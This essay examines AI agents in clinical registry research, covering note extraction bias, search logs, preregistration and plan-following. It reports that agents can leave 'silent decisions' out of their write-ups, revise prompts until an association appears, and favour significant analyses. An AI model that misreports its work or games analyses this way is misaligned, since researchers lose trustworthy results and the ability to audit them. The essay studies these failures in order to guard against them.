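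This remedy depends on knowing when the training data end. Companies update the models behind their services, and an agent with web access can read last week's papers. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, recommends using a model with fixed, public weights and testing it on material published after the weights were released. Researchers may also have to wait for new data. MIMIC-IV has no patients recent enough, and in UK Biobank only illnesses that volunteers develop after the cutoff would count as new outcomes.

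A cohort that nobody has published on avoids the delay. But it is hard to be sure that nobody has, because hospitals contribute patients to national registries and pooled studies, and a paper on the pooled data may include the same patients under a different cohort name. Hiding published papers from the model also leaves doubt. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), which tests research agents on data from 40 published studies, hid each source paper and cut off the literature before that paper's publication date. It reports that these steps still cannot guarantee that the model's training data contained no related papers.

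For the registry, I would start with the simplest check and have a person search for papers on the same patients before each test. If a paper already reports the association, I would test the hypothesis on another hospital's patients instead.

### Models seldom propose that nothing happens

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the largest study of the quality of model proposals, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had 26 models propose hypotheses for it. Then 5,259 preprint authors gave usable ratings of hypotheses for their own papers.

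The human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Web search did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned to predict effects from a literature that seldom includes null results.

In an ordinary two-sided test, the prediction does not change the p-value, so this bias does not by itself create false positives. It does affect which questions the model asks. In the registry, 950 of the 1,000 pairs have no effect, and showing that a widely used drug does not harm the kidneys would be useful. Such a study needs a limit, set in advance, on how much harm the team would tolerate, and enough kidney injuries in the data to rule out a larger harm. An agent choosing its own questions will probably not set up such a study, so a person should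 ask for it.

A second model is a poor filter for hypotheses. Bao and colleagues tried model judges that placed almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while experts rated weak ideas harshly. The judges' scores never correlated with the experts' above 0.35. On a nine-point novelty scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated model hypotheses at 6.67 and the authors' own at 4.36. Newer judges may be stricter, and knowing that a model had written the hypotheses may have influenced the experts' ratings.

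Agreement between models doesn't add much evidence either, so three models naming the same drug amount to roughly one opinion. In Zou and Liu's experiments, the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model correlated at 0.89 to 0.99, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using a single answer.

### Keeping a search log

A search log records every hypothesis and analysis that the model tried, including those it dropped. Here are three entries from an invented log for the registry:

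| Hypothesis | Where it came from | Analysis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drug raises kidney injury | Model's own proposal; a person then found a 2021 paper on this registry | None yet | Sent to another hospital's patients |
| The same, in men over 70 | Table of injuries by drug, age and sex in the exploration set | One regression, p = 0.004 | Carried forward to the confirmation set |
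| A diabetes drug lowers hip fracture | Variable names only | Three regressions, smallest p = 0.21 | Dropped |

The second column, which a list of p-values would leave out, shows whether the confirmation set is fresh for each hypothesis.

Some people argue that agents will make research more transparent, because software can record every step and human analysts rarely do. Human records are poor. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) cites a project in which many human teams analyzed the same data, and the choices the organizers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results. Gunsilius and colleagues add that an agent, unlike a person, can start again from the same prompt with no memory of its first attempt, so others can examine how it makes choices.

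But Ashton (2026) argues in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* that analysis by chat leaves no auditable record unless the analyst builds one. Each new specification takes seconds, the model does not flag earlier ones, and the conversation makes every change feel like a refinement. Coding agents usually save more than a chat window does, but not always enough. The records in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) kept only excerpts of what the agents had read, so the researchers could not fully reconstruct what the model had seen. For the registry, even a brief look at an outcome table matters as much as a test.

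The safest arrangement is to route every query and script through one program that saves the code, full output, time and model version in a folder the agent cannot change. The log should also include abandoned sessions and any prompt that a person reworded after seeing a result.

The team should build the list of analyses from the saved code, not from the agent's account of it. Balaji and colleagues call choices that are in an agent's code but missing from its write-up "silent decisions". Dropping a group of patients is one example. Their system extracts each choice from the code and links it to the lines that implement it. It does not start from a fixed list of categories, because such a list can miss many choices. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered in Bertran and colleagues' study fitted none of the categories prepared for them.

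Someone can test a log by picking a number from the draft paper and trying to trace it to the script, the data and the hypothesis behind it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes such questions as an acceptance test, and holds that a record of every prompt and command is insufficient if it can't be used to answer them. A separate agent can do the tracing. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gives its audit agents the saved checkpoints, memory files and version history, and in one configuration their access to the record is read-only.

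I think the argument for agents is right about what is possible, and a good log makes undisclosed searching much easier to catch. But a log can't make an exploratory p-value valid, because it omits the analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different. The agent's stated reasons don't reliably show what those analyses would have been. In the immigration study, Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant.

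A log also starts with the first prompt, so it leaves out any earlier search that produced the hypothesis. In the kidney example, the second team's log would show one hypothesis and one test, even though the hypothesis came from a search in somebody else's study years earlier. Asking the model where an idea came from will not reliably uncover this, because many of the references in Patel and colleagues' study were unverifiable. A person has to search the literature and record the idea's source in the log.

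## Extracting variables from clinical notes without biasing the test

A sealed confirmation set and a full search log help prevent false findings that come from searching through many hypotheses, but they do not correct errors in the variables. Many facts that a clinical study needs exist only as free text. For example, a doctor may type "dizzy on standing since last week" into a note without anyone entering a code for dizziness. A language model can turn thousands of such notes into a column of yes and no answers, which the regression then treats as facts. If the language model makes different mistakes about patients who took a drug than about patients who did not, the regression can show an effect that does not exist.

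### From a note to a column of data

To extract a variable, a researcher writes a prompt with a question (did this patient have dizziness?), a list of allowed answers and rules for unclear cases. A program sends the prompt to the model with each patient's notes and stores the answers in a table. Sensitivity and specificity describe the quality of the answers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the model marks as not having it.

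Language models do very well on tidy text. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract 14 variables from 40 letters that other language models had written about invented lung cancer patients. It was more than 99% accurate and took under four minutes, compared with over two hours for a person.

Extracting variables from real notes is harder. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, asked 46 models whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 notes from two American hospitals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best, found 67% of the conditions that human readers had marked, and 79% of its positive answers were correct. Performance varied widely across conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models probably do better.

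Some extraction errors are predictable. In *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, the model sometimes missed diabetes when the doctor had written only that the patient took metformin regularly. It also counted diseases that a doctor had mentioned only as possibilities.

### Errors that weaken an association and errors that create one

Suppose half of the registry's 40,000 patients took a common drug, and dizziness is recorded only in the notes. Suppose also that the drug does cause dizziness, with true rates of 12% on the drug and 10% off it, and that the model reads both groups' notes equally well, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. It will mark about 12.0% of the treated patients and 10.3% of the untreated ones as dizzy, so the measured gap is 1.7 percentage points instead of 2. When the error rates are the same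 in both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.83 here, so a true gap of zero is still measured as zero.

Errors that are equally common in the groups being compared can still create an association when they affect a variable that the study adjusts for. If the model often misjudges how ill patients were, the regression adjusts for an inaccurate measure of severity. Part of the difference in outcomes between sicker and healthier patients then remains and looks like an effect of the drug.

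Suppose the drug has no effect on dizziness, and 10% of patients in each group had it. The model's specificity is 98% in both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% in treated patients and 80% in untreated ones. This gap could arise if doctors write "dizzy" for patients on a drug believed to cause dizziness and use vaguer phrases for everyone else.

| | 20,000 treated | 20,000 untreated |
|---|---|---|
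| Truly dizzy | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True cases the model finds | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Patients the model wrongly marks as dizzy | 360 | 360 |
| All patients the model marks as dizzy | 2,160 (10.8%) | 1,960 (9.8%) |

The 1-percentage-point gap is about 3.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The drug appears to cause dizziness, although the model classified 96.7% of the patients correctly.

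This false finding remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0025. It would often replicate in a sealed confirmation set too, because the same model makes the same mistakes when it reads those notes. If the set is a random half of the patients, the excess will be significant about 64% of the time.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to show that accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of bias. The simulation had 10,000 patients, about half taking a new antibiotic that multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7, and three readers who made different errors.

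| Errors the simulated reader makes | Accuracy | Estimated increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of patients wrong at random | 85.0% | 1.9 times |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 1.4 times |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 4.2 times |

The least accurate reader gave the estimate closest to the antibiotic's true risk. The other two readers were almost equally accurate, but one greatly underestimated the risk and the other greatly overestimated it.

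Yang and Wang also had eight real models score children's essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using the human scores. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones gave only a modest estimate.

### How the loop makes the errors unequal

If the model that proposed "this drug causes dizziness" also reads the notes, with that hypothesis and each patient's prescriptions in its context, it may count a phrase like "a bit unsteady this morning" as dizziness in a patient on the drug but not in someone else. Clinical trials often hide the treatment from the people who judge outcomes to prevent the same bias. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a hypothesis in the prompt changes the way a current model reads clinical notes.

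An agent can also change the extraction prompt in response to the result. If it finds no association, it may look at some notes, decide that its definition of dizziness was too narrow, add "unsteady" and "light-headed", and run the extraction again. Each revision is sensible, but if the agent stops once an association appears, it has fitted the outcome definition to the patients in the test, which is leakage.

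Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 text-labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using at least five prompts per task. The team used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos are more right-wing than Labour ones, and compared each result with that of the same regression on human labels.

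The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses and the smallest models for about 50%. Missed effects were the most common error. But GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall error rate, still produced a significant result for 26% of the hypotheses that were not significant with human labels, compared with 8% for randomly assigned labels. A researcher could have obtained a false positive for 94% of these hypotheses by choosing the right model and prompt, and for 70% by choosing among the seven best models.

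The 26% probably includes some real effects, because a hypothesis that just misses significance with human labels may still be true. Error rates were highest for such borderline results but stayed high for clear-cut ones, so borderline cases cannot explain all the errors. Accurate labels gave limited protection. On one task, a model scored 96% on F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, and still led to a wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

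Baumann and colleagues used no clinical notes, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment in medicine. In the nearest work, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), Murin ran three differently worded prompts through a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Switching from the small model to the large one changed the extracted main reason for admission in 46% to 48% of 1,500 notes. With the large model, rewording the prompt changed it in about one note in eight. Murin had no human labels and tested no hypotheses, so the study doesn't show which version is right or how often a p-value would cross 0.05.

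### Hypotheses taken straight from the letters

An agent can also skip the table and propose a hypothesis after reading all the letters at once. May and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do this with 80 of their synthetic letters and then with 160, and collected five hypotheses at each size. An oncologist checked whether the letters supported the justification for each hypothesis.

With 80 letters, all five justifications were fully correct. With 160, one was fully correct, two were partly correct and two were wrong. The oncologist still rated both hypotheses with wrong justifications as highly biologically plausible, so a clinician judging by plausibility alone would have accepted them.

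Ten hypotheses and one oncologist are weak evidence, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. Another result from the same study supports the finding, though. When May and colleagues asked the model how many patients met certain conditions, it gave the exact count less often as the number of letters rose towards 240, although it was seldom far off. A justification such as "colitis was more common in patients with this mutation" depends on such counts.

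Newer models may handle long inputs better, but an easy remedy for any model is to have it extract the variables from one letter at a time and use ordinary code for the counting.

### Freezing the prompt

The team should write and revise the extraction prompt using only notes from the exploration set. It should judge each revision by whether the answers match a careful human reader's, and never by whether they show more dizziness among patients on the drug.

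Murin revised a prompt without looking at any association, so p-values could not influence the changes. One of the three prompts often disagreed with the other two, so an automated procedure had a model rewrite it. Two rounds cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. Murin then locked all three prompts and ran them once on 150 held-out notes. Prompts that agree can all be wrong, though, so a human reader is a better standard.

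Freezing has to cover the model version as well as the prompt wording, since in Murin's study changing the model altered the answers more than changing the wording did. It should also cover the allowed answers. Murin let the models choose between "yes", "no" and "not documented" for 17 items. About 69% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", and under 2% were between "yes" and "no". For a study that only needs to know who had dizziness, combining "no" and "not documented" into one category is the more stable choice.

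After the team finalizes the prompt, a program can run it once on the confirmation patients' notes, which stay inaccessible until then.

### Hiding the drug and the hypothesis

The model that reads the notes should run in a separate session from the model that proposed the hypothesis. Its prompt should include a question about dizziness without giving a reason for it, preferably among questions about several other outcomes, and the notes should be given to it in random order.

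A program should also remove the drug's name, class and dose from the notes, because otherwise the model may use the drug as evidence for the outcome. Inferring diabetes from metformin is usually reasonable, but in a study of metformin it would lead the model to find diabetes more readily in the treated patients, because only they take the drug. Removing these details loses some sensitivity but eliminates this source of unequal errors.

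Masking will never be complete. A note may still contain a phrase such as "much better since starting the new tablets". The team can test the masking by asking another model to guess from the masked notes which patients took the drug. If the groups are equal in size and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the notes still contain clues to who took it.

Even perfect masking leaves differences in how doctors write about the two groups. If the untreated patients' notes are vaguer, the model will miss more of their cases even though it can't tell which group a patient is in. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's errors in each group.

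### Checking a sample by hand in each group

Teams often don't check enough to find this problem. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* describes a bipolar disorder study in which clinicians reviewed about 200 of some 50,000 patients. They reported the positive predictive value, which is the share of patients marked as having the disorder who actually had it.

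In the dizziness example, the false finding comes entirely from cases that the model missed. A reviewer who checked only the model's positive answers wouldn't see those cases. The reviewer would conclude that the extraction works equally well in both groups, because the positive predictive value is 83% in treated patients and 82% in untreated ones. The sample must therefore include patients from both groups whom the model marked as not dizzy.

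Random samples contain few cases of a rare condition. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 will contain about ten cases, and if the algorithm finds nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. The paper recommends sampling more heavily from the patients whom the algorithm marked as positive. The analysis must then weight the patients to correct for this oversampling.

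Dizziness is more common, but 500 notes per group would still contain only about 50 true cases, too few to reliably tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. That would take about 200 cases, or 2,000 notes, per group. A smaller sample can still correct the estimate, because the correction depends only on the average error in each group.

The human readers who check the model's output need blinding too. In *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, a study of the swelling disease lymphedema, reviewers compared the model's output with the text. A reader who has seen the model's answer will probably accept it in doubtful cases, so the sample will show too few errors. It is better for readers to judge each note without knowing the model's answer or whether the patient took the drug.

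### Correcting the estimate

Prediction-powered inference combines the model's answers for everyone with human answers for a few. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

corrected rate = model's rate among patients nobody checked + average of (human answer − model's answer) among patients somebody checked

Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose readers check 1,000 random patients in each group, and the sample matches the true rates exactly.

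| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rate among the other 19,000 | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Cases in the 1,000, according to the model | 108 | 98 |
| Cases in the 1,000, according to the readers | 100 | 100 |
| Correction | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Corrected rate | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The false effect disappears if the team corrects each group separately. A single correction for both groups, the average of the two corrections (−0.3 points), would leave the full 1-point gap.

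Correction also makes the result less certain, as it should. Without correction, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 1.6 points and excludes the true value of zero. With correction, it runs from −1.7 to 1.7. An interval based only on the 2,000 patients whom people checked would be wider still, from −2.6 to 2.6. If the drug really raised dizziness from 10% to 12%, the corrected analysis would detect this about 62% of the time, compared with about 30% for the human answers alone. The person in May and colleagues' study extracted 14 variables from each letter, and at that speed, reading 2,000 letters would take about 110 hours.

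Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea but produces a corrected value for each patient. One treated patient in 20 is in the human-checked sample, so each error found there counts 20 times. A dizzy patient in the sample whom the model missed gets a value of 0 + 20 = 20, and one whom it wrongly marked as dizzy gets 1 − 20 = −19. All other patients keep the model's answer. The treated group's total is then 2,160 + (10 × 20) − (18 × 20) = 2,000, or 10.0% of 20,000. These values look odd individually, but they average out correctly, and the team can put them into a regression that adjusts for age and illness. The method also works if readers check some kinds of patients more often than others, as long as the team knows each patient's chance of selection.

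Baumann and colleagues found less favourable results for such corrections. Mixing human and model labels without correction gave false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. Correction lowered that rate to about 5% at best, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average.

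The difference from the dizziness example probably comes from the quality of the labels. Their models often did poorly on subjective tasks, whereas the invented model is right about 97% of patients. Song and colleagues explain that when predictions are poor, the simplest form of prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, down to none, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of correction because nobody knew how well they would work with the number of expert labels researchers usually have. A cautious team would report the corrected estimate beside the one from human labels alone.

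The correction is valid only if the checked patients are a random sample, or one with known selection probabilities, and none of their notes were used to write the prompt. A prompt refined on certain notes will make fewer errors on them than on others, so the correction would be too small. Song and colleagues show a similar effect with house prices, where using the same houses to train and correct the prediction model gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

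No correction can recover what the doctors did not write down. If they ask about dizziness mostly when a patient is on the drug, the notes will show a false excess of dizziness among those patients, as happens with uneven kidney testing, even if a person reads every note without error. To avoid this, the team needs an outcome that the hospital records the same way for everyone, such as answers to a questionnaire that every patient fills in.

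## Writing down the analysis before running it

Freezing the extraction prompt settles one choice, but a study involves dozens of others, and an agent can make any of them after seeing the result unless a written analysis plan settles them in advance. Publicly posting a dated plan before running the test is called preregistration. Registration is required for clinical trials but usually voluntary for studies of existing records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies that used existing data to imitate particular clinical trials, and found that only 17 had a publicly registered protocol.

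### What a plan has to fix

Even a routine analysis leaves many choices open. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had AI agents list every choice behind the main result of 324 finance papers. The median paper involved 26 choices with 215 options in total. The most influential choice was most often how to define the outcome. In 42% of cases, the original authors had written nothing about the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the result.

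The plan should state whether each cutoff includes its boundary value. "Within 90 days" may or may not include day 90, and in the ophthalmology evaluation Claude's code dropped 184 eyes because it left out a boundary value that the original analysis had included. The plan also needs a rule for missing data, since dropping patients without a blood test can give a different result from estimating their values. And it must list every hypothesis the team will test, because the significance threshold depends on how many there are.

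A plan written only in prose leaves room to search for a significant result. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, argues that even for a simple correlation, a plan does not fully prevent p-hacking unless it includes the analysis code. An agent can write that code in minutes, so a team has little reason to leave it out.

When a model takes part in the study, the plan must also describe the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for experiments in which AI systems are the subjects, and most of it also applies when they are the analysts. Researchers record the exact model version and access date, the settings, the full text of the prompts, the limit on retries, and how many prompts and models they tried before choosing these. To show why these details matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' estimates drift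 towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is usual in people.

These details matter most when a model is still used during the test, for example to read notes. They matter less for a frozen program, which gives the same answer whichever model wrote it. The retry rule matters in both cases, because an agent allowed to rerun anything that "looks wrong" can treat an unwelcome result as a reason to try again.

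### Designing the study as if it were a trial

Registering an analysis in advance does not fix a flawed design. Suppose 4,000 patients leave hospital with high blood pressure, and 200 of them have a kidney injury in the first six months. Doctors then start half of the other 3,800 on a drug that has no effect, and 5% of each half have a kidney injury in the following six months. A program that counts injuries from discharge and groups patients by whether they ever took the drug will find 95 injuries among 1,900 users (5%) and 295 among 2,100 non-users (14%).

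The drug seems to prevent nearly two-thirds of kidney injuries because patients had to go six months without one before they could count as users. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, and it would also appear in a sealed confirmation set. Mistakes like this are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, of which 70% had at least one bias that came from the design.

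Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then state how the records will stand in for each part of it. In a trial, follow-up starts on the day a patient is assigned to a treatment. Under that rule, follow-up here starts at six months for both groups, which gives two groups of 1,900 patients, each with an injury rate of 5%.

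TARGET, the reporting guideline for these studies, appeared in September 2025. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, sets out its 21 items. The core of the guideline is two matching lists, one for the imagined trial and one for the records, which run from eligibility through treatment, follow-up and outcomes to the statistical analysis. In *Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes*, for example, the imagined trial admits only patients who have been on a stable dose of a standard blood-pressure drug for at least a month, and the matching requirement in the hospital records is at least two consecutive outpatient prescriptions.

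TARGET covers what to report at the end of a study, but a team can fill in both lists before anyone sees the outcome data. Some journals now expect studies to follow the guideline, including *PLOS Medicine*, which announced the requirement for new emulation studies in *Raising the bar for causal inference* (Lumbard, 2025).

Emulations agree moderately well with the trials they copy. Across 106 comparisons between an emulation and its trial, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between their results, rising to 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation copied the trial's design closely. Teams that emulate a published trial already know its result, which may inflate these correlations. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because records cannot provide random assignment or blinding. Without random assignment, confounding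 by anything the doctors did not record will remain.

### A sample plan for one hypothesis

The kidney hypothesis from the registry has to go to a second hospital, because an earlier paper had already reported it in the registry's own patients. A short plan for that test could look like this:

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Adults who start the study drug have more kidney injuries within 90 days than adults who start another common blood-pressure drug |
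| Origin | A 2021 paper on the first registry (72 injuries against 50 per 1,000, p = 0.04), later proposed by the model |
| Patients | Aged 18 or over; first prescription of either drug in 2022–2024 (day 0); neither drug in the previous 365 days; a creatinine test, which measures kidney function, in that period; no earlier dialysis |
| Follow-up | Day 1 to day 90, both included |
| Outcome | Any creatinine result at least 1.5 times the last one before day 0, or dialysis |
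| Adjustment | Age, sex, last creatinine, diabetes, heart failure, admissions in the previous year. Nothing recorded after day 0 |
| Test | Logistic regression, one row per patient; two-sided p-value below 0.05 |
| Missing data | Twenty sets of estimated values for missing adjustment variables, with a fixed random seed. Patients who die or leave without a recorded injury count as uninjured, and the team reports how many there were |
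| Number of hypotheses | One. The team labels every other result as exploratory |
| Expected size | 2,500 patients on each drug |
| Model and tools | Exact model version, all prompts and the final program attached; no internet access |
| Retries | One run. After a crash, a person repairs only the fault, and the team publishes both versions of the program |
| Reporting | The team posts the result within 60 days, whatever it is |

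The patient numbers come from prescription counts alone. With 2,500 patients per group, the test has about a 90% chance of detecting the 2.2 percentage point excess in the 2021 paper. However, effects found by searching are usually overestimated. If the true excess is half as large, the chance falls to about 40%, and the team should know this before it treats a null result as reassuring.

Comparing two drugs gives both groups a natural starting date, which untreated patients lack. It also makes the groups more alike, since all the patients needed treatment. Doctors may still test one group's kidneys more often than the other's, so the team should also report the number of creatinine tests per patient.

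Before registering, the team can run the program on simulated patients. According to *Why I like preregistration* (2025), the main benefit of preregistration is that it makes researchers construct a possible world, simulate data from it and try their methods on those data. If the team builds in an excess of 2 points and the program reports 1 or 4 on average, the team learns, without using any real outcomes, that something is wrong with the program.

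### What a date proves when the data already exist

When doctors register a trial before recruiting anyone, there are no outcomes for them to look at. The patient registry's outcomes, however, have been on a server for years. A team could run the kidney comparison on Monday, see 72 against 50, register a plan for it on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. The registration date would be genuine, and the p-value would again be 0.04 because the data and the comparison are the same. So for existing data, the date shows only when the team posted the plan, and they may already have seen the result.

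Researchers can also exploit knowledge of similar data. Maziarz observes that they have an incentive to publish novel results and that empirical results are fragile. Someone who knows from other hospitals that the excess appears at 90 days but not at 180 can register the 90-day analysis without opening this hospital's file.

Several arrangements provide better evidence than a registration date. *Enabling Confirmatory Secondary Data Analysis by Logging Data Checkout* proposes that data repositories log access the way a library logs loans, so that researchers can show they registered their plan before they obtained the data. The log would not show whether a colleague had passed on a table, and it is little help with data that anyone can already download. Sealing the outcomes provides stronger evidence. The strongest arrangement is for an independent data holder, such as the hospital's data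 office, to keep the outcomes, run the registered program once and send back the output.

If none of that is possible, the team can at least declare what it already knows about the data. *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (Van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) provides a template and tutorial for existing data. In the form based on it, *Preregistration Template for Secondary Data Analysis*, each author links to a profile so that readers can judge from earlier publications what that person probably knew. A language model has no such profile and may have been trained on every paper about the dataset. As the closest equivalent, the team can state the model's version and training cut-off, along with the results of a person's search for earlier papers on the same patients.

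Agents have one advantage here, because a team can have one write the plan in a new session with no access to outcomes, then publish the session's complete record. Readers can then check what information the agent had when it wrote the plan, but not what the person who wrote the prompt had already seen.

### Hundreds of plans, one publication

Preregistration used to take some effort, which discouraged abuse. Some economists had argued that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration because the effort it takes replaces the restraint that cost used to provide. But a model can now write the plans as easily as it runs the analyses, so much of that effort is gone too.

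Suppose an agent registers a separate, careful plan for each of the registry's 1,000 drug-outcome pairs and then runs them all. It will get about 47 false positives and 40 real effects. Each false positive will have a public plan, dated before the test, that the agent followed exactly. If the team publishes a few of these and never mentions the other tests, a reader who checks the registrations will find that each published analysis matches its plan.

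A researcher can register many very similar experiments so that one of them is bound to succeed. *How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) called this "overissuing" before language models made it easy. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* explains that the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free site where many researchers register plans, lets them keep a plan private for a time. There are good reasons for this, such as protecting an idea, but it also makes overissuing harder to notice, because the failed plans can stay hidden while the successful one is published.

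Registering related plans as a group is part of the remedy. *One preregistration to rule them all*, from the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF, advises researchers to state in advance which results they will report together and to link plans that share data. Honest teams can do this now. To guard against dishonest ones, a registry could require a standard identifier for the dataset and show beside each plan how many others cite the same dataset. It could also publish the title, dataset and date of private plans, and mark plans whose results are overdue. A reader who sees "1 of 1,000 plans by this team on these data" would know that a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

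Nobody has tested these suggestions against a determined user with several accounts. The data holder is in a better position because it can release outcomes for one registered plan at a time and publish a list of every release.

OSF, a registry that also hosts preprints, has seen a noticeable rise in preprints that appear to be wholly or largely the work of AI tools, according to the Center for Open Science's *Evaluating AI impact on open research infrastructure*. It is considering detecting unusual user behaviour, adding submission steps and changing when material becomes public. The same measures might work for analysis plans. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes publicly preregistering all AI-generated hypotheses and experiments. Readers could then count the failures, if registries also made them easy to find.

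### How agents follow a plan

A plan protects the test only if the program follows it. The best clinical evidence on this comes from Wu and colleagues' ophthalmology evaluation, which compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a published analysis of the same eyes. In nine runs, Claude received only the outcome definitions and wrote its own plan, and it chose suitable statistical methods every time.

The quality of the plan did not predict the quality of the code. One of the two best plans specified eyesight as a continuous measure, in steps of five letters on the eye chart, but the program treated it as categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the model, but the program included it. The vaguest of the nine plans led to the most accurate cohorts. Nine runs are too few to show that good plans produce bad code, but they do show that a good plan can't be relied on to produce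 good code.

In another nine runs, the investigators gave Claude a detailed plan. One run failed completely. Wu and colleagues write in their summary that the other eight met the reference cohort size, but their table lists one that did not. The plan had an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, but the programs that adopted the plan's more complex data layout included that number. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models copy the steps a plan describes more reliably than they follow an instruction to omit something.

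The effect on the results varied between runs. In the published analysis, each extra five letters of eyesight at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43% (a hazard ratio of 1.434). Four of the eight runs came within 1% of that hazard ratio. The other four gave 1.219, 1.260, 1.261 and 1.264. The last three are wrong, but they agree closely and came from three different ways of using Claude, so a researcher who saw only those would be reassured.

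Agreement between runs therefore does not confirm a result. Repeating a run reveals errors that vary between runs, but the same model tends to make the same mistake each time. When Claude wrote its own plans, the boundary error recurred in all six runs in two of the modes. Asked in a separate session without any files, the model could state the published cohort size of 5,978, but it did not check its own count of 5,794 against that figure.

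Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert compare the program's model formula with the plan line by line. They also advise stating whether each boundary value is included, naming the programming language and avoiding words such as "may" and "consider". One run switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which made the statistical model look much better at prediction than it was. The output showed no sign of the error. The evaluation covered one clean dataset and one language model, and newer language models may follow plans more closely, but a line-by-line check is a small effort to avoid a wrong result.

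### Fixing the grid before estimating

Gao and Xiao's agents show how to build such checks into the work. Their task was to find out how far published finance results depend on the analysis, by re-estimating each one under many defensible alternatives. The agents, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, worked in this order:

1. One group rebuilt the data. These agents were not allowed to estimate the effect of the treatment on any outcome.
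2. Another agent reproduced the paper's main result. If it came out differently, an auditor looked for errors but could not search for analyses that came closer to the published figure.
3. An agent listed the choices and their options. A second agent, the choice auditor, rated each option against written rules, and rejected 21% of them as invalid.
4. The choice auditor combined the remaining options for the four to eight most important choices into a grid, typically of 192 analyses, and fixed the method for calculating p-values.
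5. Only then did an agent estimate the alternatives, all of them, and a different agent checked its program.

In the first round, the separate check found a critical error in the programs for 49 of the 324 papers and a serious one in 186. After repairs, no critical errors remained open, but 69 papers still had a serious one. The auditors were also language models, so they may have missed errors they would have made themselves.

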